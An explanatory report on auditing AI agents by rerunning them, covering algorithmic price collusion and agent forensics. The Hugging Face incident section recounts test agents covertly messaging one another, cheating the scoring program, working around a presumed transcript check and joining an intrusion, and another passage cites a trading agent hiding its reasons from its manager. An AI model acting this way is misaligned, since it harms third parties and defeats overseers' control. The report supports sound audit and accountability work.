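# Rerunning a deployed agent in simulation as evidence of how it behaved strategically

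## What a rerun is and what it is asked to show

A software agent is a program that acts for its owner without asking permission at each step. Such agents set prices, place bids, trade securities and, now that language models are good enough, carry out long tasks on a computer. When several agents interact, the best action for each depends on what the others do, and an agent may collude with a competitor, retaliate against it, or conspire with other agents against the wishes of the people who deployed them. A rerun is a new execution of an agent, or of the training that produced it, meant to show how the agent behaved in the field, meaning in its real deployment rather than in a simulation. Investigators of human cartels cannot put a sales manager back in an earlier situation and watch what she does when a rival cuts its price.

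Suppose an auditor has a year's record of every price, sale and cost for two online sellers whose software sets their prices. Prices stayed far above the competitive level, and the auditor suspects the two agents of colluding. High prices alone do not prove this. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A government price floor would also keep prices high without such strategies, and so would poor learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which sellers without foresight or memory held back even more output than sellers that had both, although sellers without memory cannot punish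 a rival for its past prices or output.

The auditor's suspicion therefore bundles together several questions, and a rerun that answers one of them may be useless for the next:

1. What did the agent do? Which prices did it charge, when, and on what information?
2. Would it do the same again in the same situation, or did the record catch a rare draw?
3. What rule did it follow? The rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action is its policy, whether that rule is fixed or still learning.
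4. What would have happened had a rival acted otherwise, for instance by cutting its price in June?
5. How did the agent come to behave this way: through its design, the rivals it learned against, or luck in its training?

The answers can differ. An agent may charge a high price every day under a policy that ignores rivals, so it would not have responded if a rival had cut its price in June. Or it may punish rivals' price cuts under a policy that only one training run in fifty would have produced. That rarity matters a good deal to a regulator deciding whether to act against the software's vendor, but it makes no difference to the customers who overpaid.

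### Four kinds of rerun

Log replay feeds the agent its recorded inputs while everything outside the agent repeats its recorded behavior. If the agent returns the recorded prices, the auditor has good reason to think that the software being tested is the software that acted, and that the record is accurate. Log replay is therefore useful evidence of what the agent did, but a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the agent charged 1.78 on the day in question but charges 1.60 in the replay because the auditor has changed one input. The recorded rival still charges what it did a year ago, even though the agent has now undercut it, so from that moment the replay shows a market that could not have existed.

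An interactive simulation replaces the recording with simulated rivals and customers that react. The auditor typically runs the agent's policy frozen, with learning switched off, then forces one seller to cut its price and watches the response. This gives evidence of the rule the agent followed. It also gives evidence of what would have happened if a rival had acted differently, provided that the simulated rivals respond as the real ones would have.

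Sources disagree somewhat about freezing the agent. The 2019 *Algorithms and Competition Working Paper*, by the French Autorité de la concurrence and its German counterpart, warns that a large number of test inputs may alter an algorithm that learns from them. Freezing removes that risk. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*, accept that an isolated copy with frozen parameters gives the tester more control, but say it behaves unrealistically. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, consider the frozen policy the relevant one, because the policy that reaches a market is the one its developer trained offline. Which view is right depends on the deployment. If the agent kept learning from live sales, a frozen copy shows only how it was on a single day, and the auditor has to choose which day's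 version to test.

Resampling restarts the agent many times from one point in its recorded history. If the history is left unedited, the restarts show how often the agent takes an action, such as raising its price in 70 of 100 runs, which is evidence of whether it would do the same again. Researchers can also make one edit to the history, such as deleting a message or changing a rival's price, to test how the agent would have responded under different circumstances. If the agent's policy involves no chance and its surroundings don't change, every unedited restart produces the same run. Resampling is therefore a natural fit for agents built on language models, which usually draw their words at random.

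In retraining, the auditor runs the training procedure again, usually many times with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws in a run). If 95 of 100 new agents price high, the design is the likely cause, but if only three do, chance played a large part. Retraining is the only one of these methods that addresses how the agent came to behave as it did, but it produces new agents rather than testing the one under suspicion.

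### One record, many strategies

The policy is the hardest thing for the auditor to get from a record. One seller might charge 1.775 every day whatever happens, while another charges 1.775 until a rival undercuts it, then drops to the competitive price for as long as the undercutting lasts. Only the second seller, which responds to a price cut, fits Harrington's definition of collusion. If nobody undercuts them, the two leave identical records, and a longer record doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

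Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote pricing rules by hand and ran them against a scripted rival. The rival priced high, cut to the lowest possible price for five rounds and then went back up. A forgiving rule charged the competitive price for exactly five rounds and returned to the high price at the same time as the rival. An unforgiving rule dropped to the competitive price and stayed there. The two rules behaved identically until the rival's first cut, and a seller that ignored its rival could have matched them up to that point.

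Economists call situations that arose during play on-path and those that never arose off-path. When collusion runs smoothly, punishment for undercutting is off-path, because sellers never have to carry out a threat that works. The better the collusion works, the less punishment the record contains. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that market data on pricing software cover only the on-path behavior of one particular group of algorithms, and that on-path behavior alone cannot identify the mechanism behind it. The case for a rerun is that an auditor can simulate a price cut that never happened in the market and see whether the agent punishes it.

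### The standard pricing experiment

Much of what economists know about probing pricing agents comes from one small simulated market used by Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every round, they simultaneously choose prices from 15 options between about 1.43 and 1.97. A smooth demand formula determines how many customers buy each product and how many buy nothing, so a seller that cuts its price gains some, but not all, of its rival's customers.

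At the Nash price, about 1.473, neither seller can raise its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.925, maximizes their combined profit. Between these prices, a seller can earn more in a single round by undercutting its rival. If both charge 1.775, for example, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.322 per round. If one drops to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.775, it earns about 0.353 in that round, roughly a tenth more, and its rival's profit falls by some 30 percent. Anyone who finds both sellers at 1.775 round after round therefore has to explain why neither undercuts the other.

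The sellers set their prices by Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each seller remembers only the two prices of the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states. It keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price, 3,375 cells in all. A cell holds the seller's current estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. After each round the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

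new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next state's row)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the most closely studied version, sets how fast new experience displaces old. The discount factor δ, 0.95, sets how much the future counts. The seller sometimes picks a price at random to learn about prices it would otherwise neglect, and does so less often over time. At the exploration setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of a random price is about 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million. Otherwise, the seller charges the price with the highest value in the current row. Its policy at any moment is the list of these prices, one for each of the 225 rows. Calvano and colleagues treated a pair of sellers as settled once neither seller's list had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row, and they ran 1,000 such sessions for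 each choice of parameters.

The usual yardstick for the result is the collusion index, which places the average price on a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the monopoly price. For an average price of 1.775:

(1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452 ≈ 0.67

That is a typical outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in this market and found a mean index of 0.668. Calvano and colleagues measured profits instead of prices, so their figures are not directly comparable. Two sellers charging 1.775 are about 67 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but about 87 percent of the way from Nash profit to monopoly profit, because profit changes little near its peak.

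Outcomes also varied a good deal between sessions, which the averages don't show. The two sellers start out as equals, but both settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. In another 37 percent, each held a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest, prices cycled. Identical designs produced different agents, so training one agent may be an unreliable way to learn about another.

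The experiment is a limited model of real commerce. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. Q-learning also needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, though *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices in the same market much faster in some runs. The experiment's simplicity is useful for studying reruns because the whole policy is stored in a table, which a researcher can read to check whether a testing method gave the right answer.

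The table also shows how little a record reveals about a seller's policy. A pair that has settled on constant prices visits only one of 225 states, so the record reveals one entry in each seller's list and leaves the other 224 unknown. With 15 possible prices for each unknown entry, about 10²⁶³ policies per seller fit the same record. Nearly all of them are absurd, but they include both the harmless seller's policy and the punishing seller's.

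### Testing an algorithm on simulated inputs

Harrington first proposed closing this gap by experiment, in response to a legal problem. American courts do not treat collusion, as economists define it, as unlawful in itself. They look for an agreement, and in practice for communication between the firms, partly because nobody can inspect the pricing strategy in managers' heads. Harrington observed that with a pricing algorithm "the firm's strategy is, in principle, observable." He proposed banning certain pricing algorithms outright and described two ways to find out whether a firm uses one.

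Static testing means examining the program without running it. This can work for a Q-learning seller, because the tester can read the policy from its Q-table. It mostly fails for a deep neural network, whose behavior arises from layers of numerical weights with no readable meaning. Dynamic testing means running the program on chosen inputs, such as recent prices and costs, and recording the prices it sets. Harrington expected authorities to depend on dynamic testing in practice.

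To decide which properties to ban, he outlined a research program in three steps. Researchers would let learning algorithms loose in simulated markets until some arrived at collusive prices and others at competitive ones. They would then look for properties that the collusive algorithms share and the competitive ones lack. Finally they would run the learning again with those properties forbidden, to see whether high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed undistorted. He measured the worth of a candidate property by a likelihood ratio:

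probability that a collusive algorithm has the property / probability that a competitive algorithm has it

A test that flags 90 percent of collusive algorithms and 10 percent of competitive ones has a likelihood ratio of 9. A test that flags nearly every algorithm has a ratio close to 1, so a positive result is almost no evidence of collusion, however incriminating it looks. The same arithmetic applies to any pattern an auditor sees in a rerun.

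Competition authorities have taken up the idea cautiously. France's Autorité de la concurrence and its German counterpart list testing an algorithm on chosen inputs as one way to investigate it, alongside reading its code and analyzing its past inputs and outputs. They see the main advantage of such tests as the ability to vary one small thing at a time. *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny* (Feiglin, 2020) proposed giving Australia's competition authority an explicit power to experiment with firms' algorithms. Britain has gone furthest toward such a power. *Digital Markets*, the first part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, lets the Competition and Markets Authority require a firm "to perform a specified demonstration or test." That part came into force on January 1, 2025 (Green, White and colleagues, 2025, *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK*). The regime centers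 on the largest technology platforms, so a dispute about two ordinary online sellers would probably fall outside it.

Nazzini and Henderson state the assumption behind all such testing, which is that an algorithm cannot distinguish simulated data from market data and should respond identically to identical inputs. This is sound in principle, but the inputs must include whatever the agent remembers, whatever it has learned up to that day and, if it acts partly at random, the random draws. Harrington acknowledged part of this difficulty at the outset, crediting the legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. A learning algorithm changes, so the one an authority tests today may differ from the one that set last year's suspicious prices. He thought an algorithm might keep adjusting its prices and still be fairly stable in the properties of interest, but an auditor would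 have to verify this for each algorithm.

The other difficulty Harrington took from Desai and Kroll is the number of possible inputs. He answered that a tester who wants to know how an algorithm responds to rivals can vary only the rivals' prices and hold the other inputs constant, repeating this over a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, do not think this is enough. Real pricing algorithms take in so many changing quantities that a tester cannot try even a small portion of the combinations, and the inputs the tester chooses may look quite unlike those the algorithm receives in use. A firm could also make its algorithm collude only on inputs that no tester would think to try, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions standards only when their software detected a test. Hartline and colleagues quote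 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They would rather audit the data an algorithm logs while deployed, by calculating its calibrated regret, which is what a seller would have gained by replacing each price it used with the best alternative in hindsight.

They are plainly right about the numbers. In the standard experiment a tester can try all 225 states in an instant, but three sellers with a memory of three rounds already make 15⁹ states, about 38 billion, even without stock levels or the day of the week. However, the objection matters most for a regulator who wants to certify an algorithm as harmless in every market it might enter. An auditor with a year's record only needs to test the situations in that record and the departures from them that a rival could plausibly have made. From a settled price in the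 standard experiment, the rival could have charged only fourteen other prices in the next round. Two worries remain. The simulated situations may differ from those in the field, and if the firm had reason to expect a test, there may have been concealment.

For such an auditor, a valid rerun has to meet four conditions. The agent must be the version that acted, with the parameters it had at the time. Its rivals must be the same or respond as the originals did, because agents that keep prices high with the partner they trained with may not do so with an unfamiliar one. The history must also match. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started their scripted unforgiving seller from a random past price, it treated that price as a defection and switched to the Nash price at once, which made it indistinguishable from a seller that always competes. Finally, the environment must match the original, even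 in details that seem harmless. When the same researchers trained sellers with a menu of 200 prices instead of 15 and changed nothing else, the average collusion index was 0.23 instead of 0.64. Retraining requires only the same training procedure rather than the same agent, but it provides evidence only about the kind of agent that procedure tends to produce.

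## Recovering the agent and the record of its actions

An auditor can rerun an agent only if somebody has kept it, and most agents are more than one file. The Q-learning seller in the standard pricing experiment is almost a single file because it is little more than its table. An agent built on a language model includes the model, written instructions, a program that passes text between the model and the outside world, the tools it can use, and its notes from earlier work. Its owner can change any of these without changing the others.

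### What to preserve

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Rerunning the agent requires a more exact list.

| What to preserve | What the auditor loses without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights or learned tables, as they stood on the date in question | The agent itself; tests of a later version are evidence about the later version |
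| Prompts, both standing instructions and the particular task | The means to tell the model's own tendencies from its owner's orders |
| Surrounding software | Knowledge of what information reached the model and which of its outputs took effect |
| Tools, with the arguments and results of every call | The agent's surroundings after its first action |
| Memory carried over from earlier sessions | The link between an old event and a later decision |
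| Sampling settings, such as how much randomness the model's word choice allows | The correct odds of each action |
| Random state: the seed and the position reached in the random sequence | Exact repetition of randomized moves |
| Time-stamped inputs | Proof of what the agent could have known when it acted, and of who acted first |

The date matters because models change under the same name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, so anyone testing the new version would have misjudged a conversation from the week before. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents built on language models, that vendors update the models they host, so a firm that rents one may not be running the version it validated.

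The wrong prompt can mislead an auditor just as badly. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a South African political controversy in unrelated conversations. Rerunning the same weights with the old instructions would not have revealed this. Ezell and colleagues illustrate why tools matter with a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's orders but gives bad, generic advice whenever a usage limit blocks the lookup. An auditor who reran the agent with a lookup that always worked would never see that advice.

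An auditor can easily overlook an agent's memory because its effects come late. In a hypothetical example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads a false headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys shares on days 3 and 5. If the auditor restores only the inputs from day 5, the headline is missing, and that day's purchase looks either inexplicable or like the agent's own idea. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything they consider necessary to reconstruct a single decision: the time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between order and intent, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention.

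Nobody can recompute a language model's weights from a log of its conversations, but an auditor can recompute a Q-learning seller's table for any later day from an old copy and a complete log of prices and profits since. The auditor applies the update formula round by round. If a single round is missing, one cell will be wrong, and the error can spread because the formula uses the best value in one row to update cells in others.

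### Feeding the agent its own inputs

The first test is log replay, one decision at a time. The auditor restores the agent's recorded state before each decision so that one mismatch doesn't cause others. The test produces a count of matches and a list of mismatches to explain one by one.

In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) ran this test on an agent that plays bargaining, price-negotiation and persuasion games against people and other programs. The agent follows written rules and uses no language model. After its developers froze the rules, it logged 139,072 decisions that involved no chance, and the replay reproduced 139,071 of them to the cent. The exception was a decision to accept an offer, where a statistic the agent consulted had changed between the game and the replay. The fault therefore lay in the restored inputs, and an auditor should check those first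 when nearly everything else matches.

The agent also made 77,401 partly random moves as a seller deciding whether to recommend a product. Srivastava and Aqlan could check these moves only by their overall rate, with the seller recommending the product 74.6 percent of the time. With so many moves, chance would shift that rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, so a rate of 70 percent in a rerun would clearly indicate the wrong agent or the wrong inputs. But a seller that recommends bad products at random could have the same overall rate as one that recommends them only to buyers who cannot retaliate. The timing of such moves may be what matters for a question about strategy, and the developers could have checked it with a saved random state.

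A high match count can also be weak evidence. If a seller charged 1.775 on 360 days of the year, a one-line program that always returns 1.775 would match 98.6 percent of its decisions. The auditor should therefore count matches separately for the days on which the price changed. Even a perfect score on those days confirms only that the auditor has the right software for the record. It doesn't show how the seller would respond to a price cut that isn't in the record.

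### Why language models give different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often does not.

One cause is rounding. Many models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The order of addition changes the answer, and a model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

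Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at temperature zero in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They gave a small reasoning model the same mathematics problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. The responses diverged at some point on over 90 percent of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2 percent in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. Divergence starts where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but under another configuration "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so a long chain of reasoning can reach a different conclusion.

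Answers can vary on a single, unchanged machine because the server handles several users' requests at once, and the size of each batch affects how it splits up the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls rounding an incomplete explanation, because the core calculation can repeat exactly when the same requests are processed together. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as the main reason for the variation in September 2025, and a passage quoted by Willison (2025) adds that it also affects servers running on ordinary processors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company sent one input to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. An auditor who has preserved everything in the table above may therefore still fail to reproduce a decision, because nobody recorded how busy the server was.

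Firms can prevent batching from changing a model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch. In 50 trials, one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in the new mode. The new mode slowed the model by about 34 percent on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this and similar work that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem. That is probably right for future deployments, but the firm has to turn the mode on and accept the slowdown before anything goes wrong, because an auditor cannot apply it to past runs.

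Agents that use tools have more opportunities to diverge. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs of such agents on identical inputs. Ren and colleagues count over 4,700 runs. The most capable models were 50 to 96 percent repeatable, depending on the model and task. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20 to 42 percent of the time. When the test program could not find a permitted decision in a model's text, it filled in a default, and the logs do not separate defaults from real answers, so a model that reliably failed to answer would have looked perfectly consistent. The logs also lacked consistent records of the agents' tool calls and their results, which ruled out a fuller replay.

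### What to compare when exact replay fails

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that achieves a perfect replay by storing every response from the model and returning the stored responses instead of calling the model again. This is a good test of the surrounding software, and it lets an investigator step through a run. Because it doesn't call the model, the replay cannot confirm that a preserved model is the one that acted.

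Karvonen and colleagues offer a test that does. They designed it for customers who want to check that a provider is running the promised model, but it suits an auditor with the weights and the log equally well. At each step, many servers choose the token with the highest value of

model's score for the token + temperature × random number for the token

An auditor who has the seed can regenerate the random numbers, compute the same sums with the preserved model, and check whether the recorded token would be selected. She feeds the model the prompt and the recorded reply instead of letting it write freely, and checks each position in turn, so an early mismatch does not affect the later tokens. In the experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Comparing complete answers would be a much stricter test. If mismatches occurred independently at a rate of 2 percent, a model writing freely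 would reproduce a 300-token reply only about twice in 1,000 attempts.

When the rerun scores another token above the recorded one, the auditor notes the difference in scores. A small difference is probably due to rounding, while frequent large ones suggest a different model or different settings. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by measuring how much correctly configured machines differ from one another. Within 300 tokens, their test could almost always distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. It did poorly at detecting a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when one of the models ran on different types of chip.

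The right weights do not guarantee the right agent either, because the serving software also affects how the agent behaves. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its serving software, unnoticed for weeks, had kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Rerunning those weights on software without the bug would have tested a different agent from the one customers used during those weeks.

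Without the seed, the auditor has to resample and check whether the recorded action is typical of the restored agent. Comparing decisions makes more sense than comparing wording, since two differently worded replies can set the same price. If the recorded decision never appears in 100 restarts, the restored situation may be missing something, but an action with a probability of up to about 3 percent could also fail to appear by chance. An agent that makes thousands of decisions will take many actions that rare.

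### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which the designers did not intend.

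The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. Within a week they had posted over 70,000 messages and files. They used the store to look for ways to cheat the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators believe they did so mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

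The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their access grew with each one. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any contact with the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and found it for 93. Any auditor who depends on a firm to select the records can use the same check.

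Some records were still incomplete, and the agents had altered others, though only on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which matter for judging whether one agent followed another's lead. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. Where they could check the estimates, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also powered a small share of the attacking agents, for most of the reading. The model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

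About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a different model, an internal one that OpenAI had not meant to release. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access," and that its own researchers could not use the model either. Encryption suggests the weights still exist, so a later rerun may be possible, but the investigators had to rely on records.

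The records were good evidence of what the agents had done. They also help somewhat in judging whether the agents would do it again, because many copies of one model had faced much the same choice. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack, over 90 percent took part in the attack, so taking part was probably not a rare choice for the model in that situation. But these agents had been reading one another's messages, so they were not 533 independent trials. Nobody can calculate from them how often a fresh group of agents would have built such a board and gone on to attack another company. To estimate that, the investigators would have had to restart the model many times from a point before the board existed.

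The agents' policy was still open to interpretation. Their written reasoning suggests that they joined because they expected the attack to help the group, and many recognized that it was wrong. This reasoning is a useful hypothesis, but agents don't always give their real reasons. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent acted on an insider tip and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Testing the hypothesis means changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behavior changes, and that required the model.

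For the same reason, nobody could say what would have happened under different conditions. For instance, the agents believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they spent much of their joint effort getting around this check, which OpenAI had never set up. A rerun with one line added to their instructions, saying that there was no such check, could have shown whether they would still have attacked Hugging Face. The 1,300 transcripts can't show this, because they all come from agents that weren't given that line.

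The investigation also left open how the agents came to behave this way, partly because its agreed terms excluded the model's training. The terms also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on the board. Access to the finished model would not have settled this, because the auditor would need new training runs with and without the collaboration training, repeated enough times to account for differences between seeds.

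### Who can obtain access

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access voluntarily. It negotiated seven questions with them, set the dates they could examine, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no payment, but they used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They say they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Access on these terms is far better than none, but it depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

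Competition authorities can go further in some places. Britain's can require certain large technology firms to carry out a test on demand. Feiglin reported in 2020 that Australia's could compel firms to hand over information and planned to probe Google's and Facebook's algorithms from the outside. He proposed a power to test algorithms through a direct technical connection, with a second connection for requesting a firm's data. Whether an authority could use any of these powers to examine last year's version of an algorithm depends on what the firm had to keep.

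Record-keeping duties are strictest in finance, but even there they were written for other systems. European rules in force since 2018 require investment firms to test trading algorithms and keep records of their activity. American broker-dealers that store records electronically must either prevent them from being overwritten or keep a trail that allows altered records to be restored. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and firms to keep the logs for at least six months. Its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, and six months of logs would be too little for an auditor examining a full year of prices. Ren and colleagues point out that neither the American rule nor the AI Act's logging duty settles whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning count as records.

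Financial supervisors took different approaches in 2026. In February the European markets regulator ESMA confirmed that a firm remains fully responsible for trading algorithms it buys from others, so the firm cannot send an examiner to the vendor for answers. In April, American bank regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on checking models with a version that excludes AI agents. Britain's equivalent principles do cover AI models that inform business decisions. According to Ren and colleagues, none of the supervisory texts they examined prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions.

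## Choosing the rivals the agent meets in the simulation

An auditor who has restored the right version of a pricing agent must also choose a rival for it to compete against. She can replay the rival's recorded prices, write a simple rival by hand, fit a model of the rival to the field data, or obtain the rival firm's own agent and run it. Replaying prices is easy, while obtaining a competitor's software may take a court order. Even so, using an easier substitute would be a serious mistake in the standard pricing experiment, because the agent's prices can depend heavily on the rival. The same frozen seller can price two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price with one rival and close to the Nash price with another, even when both rivals came out of the same training procedure.

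### Rivals that react and rivals that cannot

Trading firms face a similar choice when they test a strategy before risking money on it. Most use market replay, which reruns a log of past orders. The alternative is an interactive simulation of other traders. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two by measuring how far a single order moves the price.

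An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A trader who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offers first, and a large purchase uses these up and moves on to more expensive ones. The market price, measured halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, then jumps. How the price moves afterwards depends on the other traders.

For the replay, Balch and colleagues took an hour of recorded orders for one stock, more than 86,000 events, and inserted one extra order in each run. Its size ranged from 50 to 1,000 percent of the quantity on offer at the best price. The smallest orders barely moved the price. Larger ones made it jump and then drift back toward its recorded path, which took longer for bigger orders. The price returned fully after sales, but after purchases it came close without settling.

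Much of this drift comes from the method, because the recorded traders submit the same orders at the same prices as they did on the day, and those orders refill the book around the old price. The recorded traders cannot notice the purchase and decide that the stock must be worth more.

The interactive version had 100 simple simulated traders. Each decided at random whether to buy or sell, then named a price based on its own imprecise estimate of the stock's value. This time the extra order took everything on offer within 1 percent of the best price, and the price moved to a new level and stayed there. Balch and colleagues suggest three reasons. The order had removed offers that later traders would have met. It had also changed how many shares the other traders held, and therefore how much they valued one more share. Finally, some traders accept the going price when it is close enough to the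 one they want, so the new price changed their behavior.

Both versions ran on the same simulator, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) describe in *ABIDES*. The exchange and each trader are separate programs that communicate only through time-stamped messages. The most useful feature for an auditor is that each trader draws random numbers from its own sequence. If all the traders shared one sequence, an experimental trader that used one extra number would shift the numbers the others received, and the market would change for a reason unrelated to the order. With separate sequences, Balch and colleagues could run the same simulated market twice, with and without the order, and attribute the whole difference to the order. An auditor who forces a price cut in a simulated market needs a separate sequence for any rival that acts partly at random.

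Balch and colleagues don't claim to know which method is more realistic, because nobody can place a large order in a real market and also observe the same market without that order. They point out that a lasting effect is closer to existing models of how large orders move prices. But their simulated traders were crude, and the level at which the price settled presumably depended partly on the rule those traders followed.

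Replay is still reasonable when the agent is too small for anyone to respond to, like the trader who buys half of the best offer. One of two sellers in a market is never that small. Against a replayed rival, undercutting appears profitable in every round because the rival never responds. But in nearly all the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the actual partner lowered its price after the other seller cut its own. The auditor therefore needs rivals that react as the real one did, and these are hard to find.

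### The same seller with a different partner

Economists have tested how much the partner matters by rematching, or pairing a trained seller with one from a different training run. Calvano and colleagues did this with learning switched on and random exploration switched off. Their profit-based index fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and they concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. The sellers then learned to coordinate with their new partners in less than a tenth of the original training time, though they ended with somewhat lower profits.

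*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts this recovery at roughly 40,000 rounds. At 15 minutes per round, the interval the paper takes from Amazon's pricing tool, that is about 14 months, and the auditor's one-year record holds some 35,000 rounds. Two agents that kept learning from live sales could therefore have begun competing at the start of the year and been well on the way to colluding by the end. Pairing one seller's January version with the other's December version would then simulate a pairing that never occurred in the real market.

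Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested sellers with learning switched off. They reasoned that firms train their software before release, when the future competitor isn't available to train with, so what matters is how a finished policy performs against a rival it hasn't trained with. They used a version of the standard market with 20 prices. Sellers paired with their training partners reached an average profit-based index of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs. When paired with partners from runs that differed only in the seed, they played the Nash price on average, both in the first 1,000 rounds and after the sellers had settled again. When the researchers switched learning back on, a fairly high level of collusion returned, but so slowly that they doubted any firm would put up with it in a live market.

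Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on a larger scale in October 2026. They drew 2,000 random rematchings from their 1,024 trained pairs and averaged the results over all 225 possible starting situations. The collusion index fell 80 percent, from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs priced below the Nash level.

A seller learns mostly from the situations that arise with its own partner, and this explains the collapse. Suppose two pairs of sellers have both settled at a price of 1.775. After a disturbance, both pairs drop to 1.51, but the sellers in the first pair then jump straight back to 1.775, while those in the second climb back one step at a time. If a seller from the first pair is matched with one from the second, the first goes from 1.51 to 1.775 while the other moves only to 1.54. Neither seller has met this combination of prices since the early, random part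 of its training, so its next price is nearly arbitrary. That price leads to another unfamiliar combination, and the two may never return to 1.775.

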